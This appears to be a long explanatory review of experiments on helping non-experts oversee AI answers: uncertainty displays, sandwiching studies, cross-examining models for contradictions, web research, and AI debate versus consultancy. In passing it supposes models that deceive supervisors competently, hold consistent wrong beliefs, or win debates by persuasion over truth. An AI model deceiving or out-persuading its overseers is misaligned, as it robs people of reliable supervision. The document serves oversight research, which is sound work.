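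The parent with the package leaflet can come close to verifying an answer by looking it up, because comparing two doses takes no medical training. Looking things up doesn't bring an outsider that close to verifying an answer to a GPQA question. An uncertainty signal can therefore be far more useful to the parent, even if it is equally accurate in both cases.

Asking the chatbot follow-up questions is a weaker check. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again after asking it things like how confident it was or why it might be wrong. People changed their answer in 3 of 47 cases, all for the better. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

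### Why the results differ

The quality of the signal explains little of the difference between the two medical experiments, since random hedges improved accuracy in 2024 and informative percentages did not in 2026. A more likely explanation is how often people searched and corrected errors without a warning. In the 2024 control group, about a fifth of answers involved the participant's own web search, and people corrected a third of the AI's errors. In the 2026 group without a signal, participants reported searching on about half of the questions and corrected 48% of the errors. They already distrusted the AI and had the search panel in front of them, so a warning had less room to improve their accuracy. Requiring a degree may also have made the 2026 group more sceptical.

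Whether people can search for answers also affects what an experiment can show. If they can, any display that sends them to a better source will raise accuracy, even if it carries no information about whether the AI is right. Without search, as in the LSAT experiment, a warning can help only those who can improve on the AI's answer by thinking. Someone who can only guess would need a signal strong enough to justify choosing the opposite answer.

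Wording matters too, but its effects are hard to separate from those of the rest of the display. For example, a hedge at the start of an answer is harder to miss than a percentage below it. In a 2024 experiment, first-person hedges reduced reliance more than impersonal ones, although the difference in accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between phrases, labels and percentages in how accurate they made an answer seem.

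Better evidence would come from experiments whose signals are known to separate right answers from wrong ones, but few of these have tested real non-experts. One is the tiny LACIE study, in which training the model's tone nearly halved false acceptances. Kim and colleagues also cite two earlier studies. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, numerical confidence helped people answer questions and judge the sentiment of texts. In the other, by Marissa Radensky and colleagues, accurate confidence signals from a music recommender raised trust without encouraging overreliance. However, people can judge for themselves whether a text sounds positive or whether they like a song, so the sentiment and music tasks don't test whether signals help in domains people cannot verify.

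Even the ranking of the displays depends on how often the AI is wrong. If participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 79% without a signal, 73% with a percentage, 79% with scores for each step and 84% with highlighted words. Highlighting would rank first because it made people accept more answers, even though those who saw it corrected the fewest errors. All four groups would still do worse than someone who accepted every answer, who would score 90%.

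The 192 participants made 1,536 decisions, half of them about wrong answers. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time, about 77 decisions would have involved an error, and the researchers would have needed ten times as many decisions to measure how well people catch errors with the same precision.

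## Sandwiching experiments

In the experiments that showed uncertainty beside an answer, participants mostly worked with answers that the researchers had prepared in advance. In sandwiching experiments, participants interact with the model directly. They can question it for as long as they like, ask it to defend its reasoning, and clear its memory to start again. The researchers then compare participants' final answers with the answers the model gives when asked directly.

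### Cotra's design

Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in 2021. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, the model has most of the knowledge a task requires but doesn't reliably use it when someone asks directly. Non-experts, who can't judge the model's answers themselves, try ways of questioning or training it until they are convinced that it does the task well. Experts who can judge the answers stay out of this work and examine the result only afterward. The researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method and repeat the cycle. They want a method that non-experts could use successfully the first time, without experts to check the result.

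The experts give participants no answers or hints because the experiment imitates a situation where nobody could help, such as overseeing a system that knew more medicine than any doctor. Sandwiching puts ordinary people in the supervisor's position, but an experimenter can still find out afterwards where they went wrong. Participants also can't consult anything the experts have written, so a parent couldn't check a medicine's package leaflet.

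Results from sandwiching experiments may not apply to a system that knows more than every expert, or to one that tries to mislead its supervisors, because such systems may make different errors from today's models. The design also needs experts who know more than the model. Leading models now outscore the specialists on GPQA, so a new experiment with those questions would have to use a weaker model.

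### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test in 2022 with a chat model from Anthropic. To simplify the design, they let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

One task used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks four-option questions about texts of around 5,000 words. Each text takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

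| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the best automatic method by about ten percentage points on both tasks, so they also beat the deference baseline. But these figures cover only four people per task. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had scored 84% or 89% without help, because those two knew too much or read too fast to count as non-experts. Bowman and colleagues concede that excluding them also made it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

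Access to the model raised people's confidence along with their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. These averages are close to the accuracy figures, but high confidence was a poor guide to which answers were correct. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, 84 of the 100 MMLU answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%. Only 81% of those were right, so about 16 of the group's 22 errors were at maximum confidence, as were about 11 of its 14 errors on QuALITY.

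This is partly because the vote multiplies the participants' probabilities as if their judgments were independent. After rescaling, four people who are each 80% sure of the same answer would produce a combined probability above 99.9%. But all four had questioned the same model, so in Goldman's terms they were closer to four disciples of one expert than to four separate witnesses.

Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not. Their notes describe what they learned about the model, such as to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. That is a crude uncertainty signal, but they formed it with this feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points from the first half of the work to the second.

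On QuALITY, participants could also check some answers by asking the model for a quotation and then searching the text for it. That makes them more like the parent with the leaflet than like someone who can't verify anything.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations from Bowman's experiment. On MMLU, longer conversations were less likely to end in a right answer, the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examining the model had produced the gains. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. On QuALITY, conversation length made no clear difference.

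Recchia and colleagues suggest that people on MMLU simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the whole result. A person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others scores about 57% alone, as Bowman's participants did. If that person instead accepts the model's answers on the other 57% of questions, and the model gets 57% of those right, the total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored with the model.

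The match doesn't prove that people used the strategy. The calculation assumes that they could tell exactly which answers they knew, and that the model did as well on the remaining questions as it did overall. Hard questions can cause both long conversations and wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. Participants usually sent several messages even when they ended up right, so they weren't just copying the first reply. They may still have caught errors by questioning the model, but after the reanalysis, the MMLU score is no longer evidence that they did.

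The distinction matters because the strategy works only while people can answer questions the model gets wrong. In the calculation, all of the gain over the model comes from the 18% of questions that the person can answer and the model gets wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain would shrink to about two points if the model's errors fell evenly across easy and obscure questions. It would probably be smaller, since a better model's remaining errors are likely to be on questions few people can answer. When the person can't answer any of the questions the model gets wrong, as is the case from the start for a non-expert in the strict sense, the strategy amounts to accepting every answer.

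### Questioning a model without outside sources

Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with harder material to reduce the role of people's own knowledge. They describe it fully in the extended version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

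Participants gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5, and then gave their probabilities again, spending about seven minutes per question. The rules forbade web searches. The instructions explained the techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended, such as resetting the conversation and asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, a statistically significant difference. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a gap that could be due to chance.

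People moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. On average, someone who started at 50% would have ended at about 82% confidence in the model's original answer if it was right, and at about 69% if it was wrong. So the conversations gave people some information about errors, but not enough to stop them from moving towards wrong answers.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have answered incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was originally right. The override condition applies here too, because participants lost more right answers than they gained.

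Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations, along with the participants' notes, to find out how people had escaped the model's error.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several probes, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time and did not overtly contradict itself later | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
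| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant broke the rules and used an outside source | 1 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

In the 20 conversations where the model supported the right answer, a person who believed everything GPT-3.5 wrote would have done just as well, because there was no error left to catch. The 40 conversations in the top row, about a fifth of the cases where the original answer was wrong, are the best evidence in this experiment that non-experts can find errors by questioning alone.

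### Inconsistency as a signal that the user extracts

A contradiction between two replies is an uncertainty signal, although no developer built it into the interface. Looking for contradictions is like measuring agreement among repeated samples, except that the user does the sampling by hand. Resetting the conversation between samples matters because, as the instructions warned, the model tends to make later replies fit an earlier mistake, so answers within one conversation can agree just because the later ones follow the earlier ones.

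A person can also vary the questions, unlike a program that repeats the same one. One of Bowman's participants had to classify a clause in a deed that restricted future owners to single-family homes on lots of at least two acres. After a reset, the participant asked what a negative covenant is, then an affirmative covenant, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and then which of them a limit on lot size would be. After another reset, they asked the original question with its four options. Every line of questioning produced "negative covenant", the correct answer. The definitions let the participant check part of the reasoning, because anyone can see that a promise not to do something fits a restriction better than a promise to act.

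How much doubt a contradiction justifies depends on how often right answers also produce one. The 72 conversations don't show this because they include only cases where the model's original answer was wrong and the person ended up right. If people could draw contradictions from 40% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, they would get about 77 from the 192 wrong answers and about 86 from the 576 right ones. A contradicted answer would still be right slightly more often than not, so switching to the other option after every contradiction would lower accuracy.

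When a model is right 75% of the time on two-option questions, switching to the other option after a contradiction makes the user more likely to be right only if contradictions are more than three times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as common. A much weaker signal can be enough reason to call a pharmacist.

The signal also fails when a model is wrong in the same way every time. Bowman and colleagues describe a participant who asked a model about a 1939 experiment on leadership styles. In separate conversations, the participant asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work and whether authoritarian leadership had. The model answered no both times and credited democratic or "participative" leaders, so the participant chose "democratic" when the right answer was "authoritarian". The two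 replies did disagree about which style came last, with one naming laissez-faire and the other authoritarian. A careful reader could have doubted the model because of that contradiction, but still would not have had a reason to choose the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues expect simple searches for contradictions to fail against a model that deceives competently or has mistaken but consistent "beliefs". A related problem is that users may gain less from questioning newer models at length. GPT-3.5's accuracy on 72 new questions rose from 75% to 84.9% when it imitated the long exchanges of the study's most successful participant, though this was the best of 192 such attempts, so luck may have helped. The researchers think the long exchanges mainly let the model reconsider, much as step-by-step reasoning does. Current reasoning models already do this before they answer.

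Contradictions could still be useful in a more consistent model. If a better model contradicted itself on 10% of its wrong answers and only 0.5% of its right ones, each contradiction would be a strong warning, but 90% of errors would come with no contradiction. Training a model to be consistent could increase that share by removing contradictions without correcting the wrong answers.

### Web research on the AI's answer

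In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, more money and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. GPT-4 gave a reasoned answer to each question and was right on 75%. Participants gave probabilities for the two options before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of research, in which they could use any website but no AI. Allowing web research relaxes Cotra's ban on expert writing, but it is closer to what a careful member of the public would do.

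Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, some of these were about the exact meanings of the two words that distinguished the options.

Average accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Ten other people, who were not randomly assigned, used the web without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main groups, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

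Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their total shift towards a wrong answer was smaller than towards a right one, as in the preliminary experiment. Their accounts suggest that confidence rose even in wrong answers because many people looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took that as support. One legal researcher, who had not understood enough to decide, felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

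Finding no contradiction can justify slightly more confidence in an answer. Suppose a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right should move up to about 79% after finding nothing and down to 50% after finding a contradiction, and can do so without knowing the truth. But across all the wrong answers, this person's average confidence would fall from 75% to about 71%, because the large drops outweigh the small rises.

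On average, the real participants became more confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Participants may also not have allowed for how little a 20-minute search can reveal in an unfamiliar field, or for web pages that repeat the AI's mistake. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The researchers caution that the effect may be weaker with better oversight methods or expert judges.

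The research questions helped little, partly because the model that had made the error also wrote them. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those it had labelled high priority. In the first wave of the experiment, people with the suggestions did slightly worse than those without them. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for most right answers.

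Although GPT-4 and the people who only searched scored similarly, a good uncertainty signal might improve on both scores. If their errors were independent, an AI that is right 75% of the time and a searcher who is right 73% of the time would disagree on 38.5% of two-option questions, and the AI would be right in just over half of those disagreements. Someone who couldn't tell when the AI was right would do best to side with it every time and score 75%, while someone who always could would score 93%. The achievable maximum is probably lower, because questions that an AI gets wrong also tend to be harder to look up, but confidence that reliably distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones could provide part of that improvement.

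### Experiments with a confidence figure

None of these three experiments showed a confidence figure for each answer. Recchia's participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is a vaguer version of the flat report that put "80%" beside every answer. The experiments therefore test whether people can produce their own signal by questioning or research, rather than whether they could use a good one from the system.

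*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) comes closer by using 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, from sources that included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Online participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The second answer is a kind of uncertainty signal because it shows the model's most likely alternative, but it doesn't show how close the two answers are in probability.

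On the 122 questions kept for testing, this display raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people beat it by the equivalent of less than one question. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that people benefited mainly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by overriding errors.

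Other studies have shown participants an AI's numerical confidence without using a sandwiching design. Some fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) saw labels such as "low (65%)", but they also had search results to help them judge the factual claims. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned from experience to use an AI's confidence alone to predict whether it was right. The researchers generated the confidence scores and reversed the scale for one group, so that low confidence meant the AI was more likely to be right. This tests whether people can learn what a confidence score means, but not whether they can act on it in a field where they never see the answers.

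In a direct test, researchers would first measure how well the model's confidence figure separates right answers from wrong ones. They would then give non-experts the same model and questions with and without that figure. Participants would not learn the right answers during the test, and the model's error rate should be realistic.

Such a test would have to measure more than final answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that oversight studies have mostly scored whether judges reach the right verdict and have seldom checked whether they found the error. On a two-option question, a judge can easily pick the right answer without finding the error. Of the 72 people who avoided GPT-3.5's wrong answers, six had learned nothing useful and four had apparently entered an option they didn't intend. *FindTheFlaws* provides flawed solutions in medicine, science, law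 and other fields, most of them with expert notes on what is wrong. With material like this, researchers could see whether a low confidence figure helps a non-expert find the faulty step or only makes them reject the answer.

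## Debate experiments

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and each wins if the judge picks its answer. The second system has the job of finding the first one's errors, which people who question an AI on their own have to find themselves. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

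A confidence report can warn the parent about an error only if the chatbot is unsure of its answer and reports this. An opponent that wins by defending a different dose has an incentive to expose an error even if the chatbot reported 95% confidence. The opponent may still fail to expose it, especially if it is a copy of the same model and has learned the same wrong dose.

The opponent attacks right answers too, so the parent can't conclude that an answer is wrong just because the opponent objects. The parent has to judge how good the objection is. Debate therefore works only if wrong answers are harder than right ones to defend to someone who can't check them.

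Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers to the adviser is right 50% of the time.

### One round, step by step

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used two-option questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A debate went as follows:

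1. The judge read the question and gave a probability for each answer, usually close to 50%.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each had 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations marked as word-for-word from the story.
3. The judge read both statements, could comment or ask questions, and gave new probabilities.
4. The judge either stopped, which made those probabilities final, or accepted a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters replied in turn.

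*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question that shows how a judge's probability might move. An alien ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, and the judge must decide whether it is taking them to its masters or to bounty hunters. One debater argues that masters who want live captives sound like bounty hunters. The other replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but if it were false, the opponent could quote the passage that mentions them. If the opponent quotes nothing, the judge might raise the probability of the second debater's answer from 50% to 80%.

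Michael and colleagues scored judges by log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally assigned to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge who stops at 80% scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong. A judge who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages −0.72, compared with −1 for a judge who stays at 50%. A judge who says 95% but is right only 80% of the time averages −0.92, losing most of the gain over staying at 50%.

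### The early results

The earliest of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from debate. Human writers argued for each of two answers, and 194 online workers, who could see the full story, had 90 seconds to choose between them. Quotations picked by the writers raised accuracy, but the arguments did not raise it further.

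The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because they did not respond to each other. In their two-turn study, they added counter-arguments and gave selected judges up to five minutes. These judges were right on 74.8% of questions without arguments and 72.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Under a payment rule that called for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, judges got about 13% of questions wrong with or without arguments.

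In later experiments, the judge could see only the quotations from the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as well as human debaters, many of them from a university debating team. All the judges in this table are human.

| Debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
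| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues scored 60% with no help. Letting them question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

High accuracy can hide poor calibration. In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges who questioned a GPT-4 consultant were right 80% of the time, but their average score was −1.16, worse than the −1 they would have earned by immediately stating 50% confidence and stopping. Without the penalty for using about four rounds, they would have scored about −0.95, whereas equally accurate judges who always stated 80% confidence would have scored −0.72. Human debate was the only condition with an average above −1, at −0.89. These comparisons are less reliable than those from a randomised experiment because the consultancies and the AI debaters were added partway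 through the study.

### A hidden text in place of missing expertise

Hiding the story from an ordinary reader makes them a non-expert judge for the length of the experiment. It also gives the researchers an answer key and makes the judge's prior knowledge almost useless. But this judge lacks only information, and can understand the decisive sentence as well as anyone once a debater quotes it.

A line quoted from the package leaflet would likewise nearly settle the debate for the parent. But if the question is whether two medicines interact through a liver enzyme, a quotation may mean little to someone who has never studied pharmacology. The opponent can quote something equally technical, and the parent can't tell which passage matters.

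Khan and colleagues also depended on software that checked each quotation against the text. They note that without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. They add that a model's knowledge may have no source that anyone can cite or easily verify.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested how much the benefit of debate depends on the debaters seeing a text hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine sets, and other AI models replaced the human judges. When there was a hidden text, debate beat both consultancy and unaided answers for every judge except the weakest. On mathematics, science and logic questions with no hidden text, debate still beat consultancy. But of the two judges most relevant to oversight, GPT-3.5 did only slightly better with debate than when answering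 alone, and the change for Gemini 1.0 Pro could be due to chance.

The study also included *open* versions, in which the AI defends the answer it would have given anyway. In open consultancy, the AI convinced the judge about equally well whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, judges caught far more of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. On the questions without a hidden text, the AI chose correctly 84% of the time, so to improve overall accuracy, debate had to raise judges' accuracy on the wrong answers by more than 5.25 points for each point lost on the right ones. It did not do so on these questions, where the strongest judge was about as accurate in both formats and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

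### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people already have opinions about topics such as vaccines. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 judges. Half had mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

The judges assessed claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Experts had already labelled the claims by checking them against journal articles. Each judge answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers and answered again. The advisers could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Each format had 448 sessions.

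The table's last column gives the Brier score of someone with the same final accuracy who stated that accuracy as their confidence in every answer.

| Format | Accuracy, before / after | Brier score, before / after | Brier score of a flat report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% / 70.1% | 0.272 / 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% / 60.0% | 0.266 / 0.335 | 0.240 |

Always stating 50% would score 0.25, and judges started out worse than that in both formats. Debate improved their score to slightly below 0.25, while consultancy moved it much further above. More than half of the improvement under debate (0.023 of 0.041) is what stating the same confidence for every answer would have gained from the higher accuracy alone. The rest came from confidence that better matched whether the answers were right, but stating 70% every time would still have scored better than the judges' own numbers.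 The scale may explain some of the shortfall, since some judges reported confidence below 40% in their own answer to a true-or-false question, which can't be a literal probability of being right.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points both for judges with mainstream beliefs and for sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% among the mainstream judges and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among the sceptics.

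Differences between the judges weaken the comparison of debate with consultancy. All the consultancies came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges' initial accuracy was similar in both groups of sessions, so the chosen judges did not know much more about the claims. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had more practice. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that accuracy was 4 to 10% higher with debate than with consultancy.

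Consultancy also looks bad partly because the consultant was wrong about half the time. The paper's results imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time. That is better than the 70% under debate but worse than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. Consultancy would beat debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time.

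### Unfamiliar science, with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, though no outside expert checked them. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each and no hidden text to quote from.

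One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde had entered service in 1976 and that a ban had kept it off American routes. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this, but other judges have only the debaters' confident assertions to go on.

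The human experiments had 507 participants. Those who judged a single debate chose a statement, gave their confidence, read the debate and chose again. The AI judges in the next table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
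| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. This improvement is statistically significant, but the judges started below chance. Their final score of 53 right answers is only modest evidence that they could identify the right statement, since 92 people flipping coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

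Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Most of these models knew far more than the people did, although the title contrasts people with "weaker" models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the results with hidden texts. They report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also found that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge.

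The researchers also told AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about each subject. Debate made little difference to most judges with false beliefs. Among these judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions asked each judge to answer from its assigned belief but revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how the judges balanced those two instructions.

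The high starting scores matter more to a person who wants the right answer, because someone who asked GPT-5.2 directly and accepted its choice would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who read a debate. Debate is a safeguard for cases where nobody can trust the AI's own choice. With an AI that was trying to be accurate, relying on debate would have led people to many more wrong answers on these questions.

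### Votes weighted by confidence

Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had separately judged the same debate, then calculated each group's decision. By simple majority vote, 62.5% of the 72 groups were right after the debate, up from 43.1% before it.

In a *confidence-weighted* vote, each person's vote counts in proportion to their stated confidence. One judge at 95 would outvote two at 40 and 45. With this method, the share of correct groups rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for people in the study. But it beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72, both before and after the debate. Most of the benefit came from combining judges. If three people judge independently and each is right 59% of the time, their majority is right about 63% of the time.

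In a separate condition, talking in small groups after reading the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### The judge's remaining doubt

The judge's remaining doubt at the end of a debate is itself an uncertainty signal. The parent might read arguments for 140 mg and 210 mg, end up only 60% confident in 210 mg, and phone the pharmacist. This signal doesn't depend on the AI's willingness to report its own uncertainty. Michael and colleagues hope that it will let debate "fail gracefully" when the arguments are too complicated to follow, because a confused judge would stay near 50%.

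The experiments can show whether judges were less confident when they were wrong. The table shows how accurate judges were when their confidence reached a given level.

| Experiment | Confidence | Share of judgments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden text | 75% or more | 65% | 94% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 95% or more | – | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, no hidden text | 75 or more | – | 74% |
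| Carro and colleagues, no hidden text | 85 or more | 27.6% | 75% |

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the signal was good enough to act on. If 88% of all judgments were right, the 35% of judgments below the cut-off contained about two thirds of the errors. Sending that 35% to an expert who is right 95% of the time would raise overall accuracy from 88% to about 94%.

Judges' doubt was a much weaker sign of error in debates about unfamiliar science. Only about a quarter of judgments reached a confidence of 85, and three quarters of those were right, compared with about 56% of the rest. Carro and colleagues labelled their scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so an 85 may not have meant an 85% chance of being right. Their judges were also newcomers who judged one debate each, while Khan and colleagues had trained and selected theirs. The weaker result may therefore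 be due to the judges as well as the lack of a text to quote.

Mistakes made with high confidence do the most damage because nobody checks those answers. In the earlier example, an error costs $100 and consulting an expert who is never wrong costs $10. A judge who is 95% sure would skip the consultation, since the expected loss from answering alone would be $5 by the judge's estimate. But Michael and colleagues measured 88% accuracy, which makes the expected loss $12, so the judge should have consulted the expert. The judges in that study were overconfident even though they saw the right answer after every debate.

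In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 under consultancy, while their accuracy fell slightly. Under debate, their confidence rose from 58 to 68, and their accuracy also rose.

Judges could use the AI's stated confidence alongside their own doubt, but the human judges in these experiments did not see how confident the AI would have been in its own answer. A debater's confidence would mean little if the researchers had assigned its side. The same model's confidence before the debate, when it could choose its own answer, would be more useful.

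Carro and colleagues weighted the votes of AI juries by the judges' stated confidence. After the debate, juries of seven were right 62.1% of the time with weighted votes and 56.3% with equal votes. But the weighted juries had already scored 63.1% before the debate, so weighting by confidence may have helped while the debate did not.

### Whether persuasion outruns truth

A debater wins by persuading the judge, and can do so while being wrong. Training systems to win debates could therefore produce the same problem as training them for approval, with two skilled persuaders instead of one. Goldman's warning about smooth answers applies to both debaters.

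Khan and colleagues answer that the opponent changes what persuasion does. They made debaters more persuasive by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and submitting the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. They then measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ beats one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

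The truthful debater's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two debaters' ratings, so raising both ratings by the same amount changes nothing. A truthful debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above wins 76%. Khan and colleagues found that the truthful side's lead grew as debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy rose with it. A consultant has no opponent, so extra persuasiveness only makes the judge agree more often. If half of the consultants defend wrong answers and all are perfectly persuasive, the judge is right 50% of the time. In the experiment, more persuasive consultants did lower the judge's accuracy.

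Judges were also more accurate in debate, and less accurate in consultancy, with human debaters than with the less skilled GPT-4, though these differences could be due to chance. Quanta Magazine reports that when Michael's group trained AI debaters to win, non-expert judges became better at recognising the truth.

The evidence is weaker for questions that don't involve a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues found that debaters generally did better when defending the right answer, but on questions without a text, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness with AI judges and with debaters whose earlier training had encouraged honesty, which may have made them poor liars. Reading both sides is also not enough by itself. Recchia and colleagues showed some participants arguments for both options, and these participants did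 not do significantly better than the rest.

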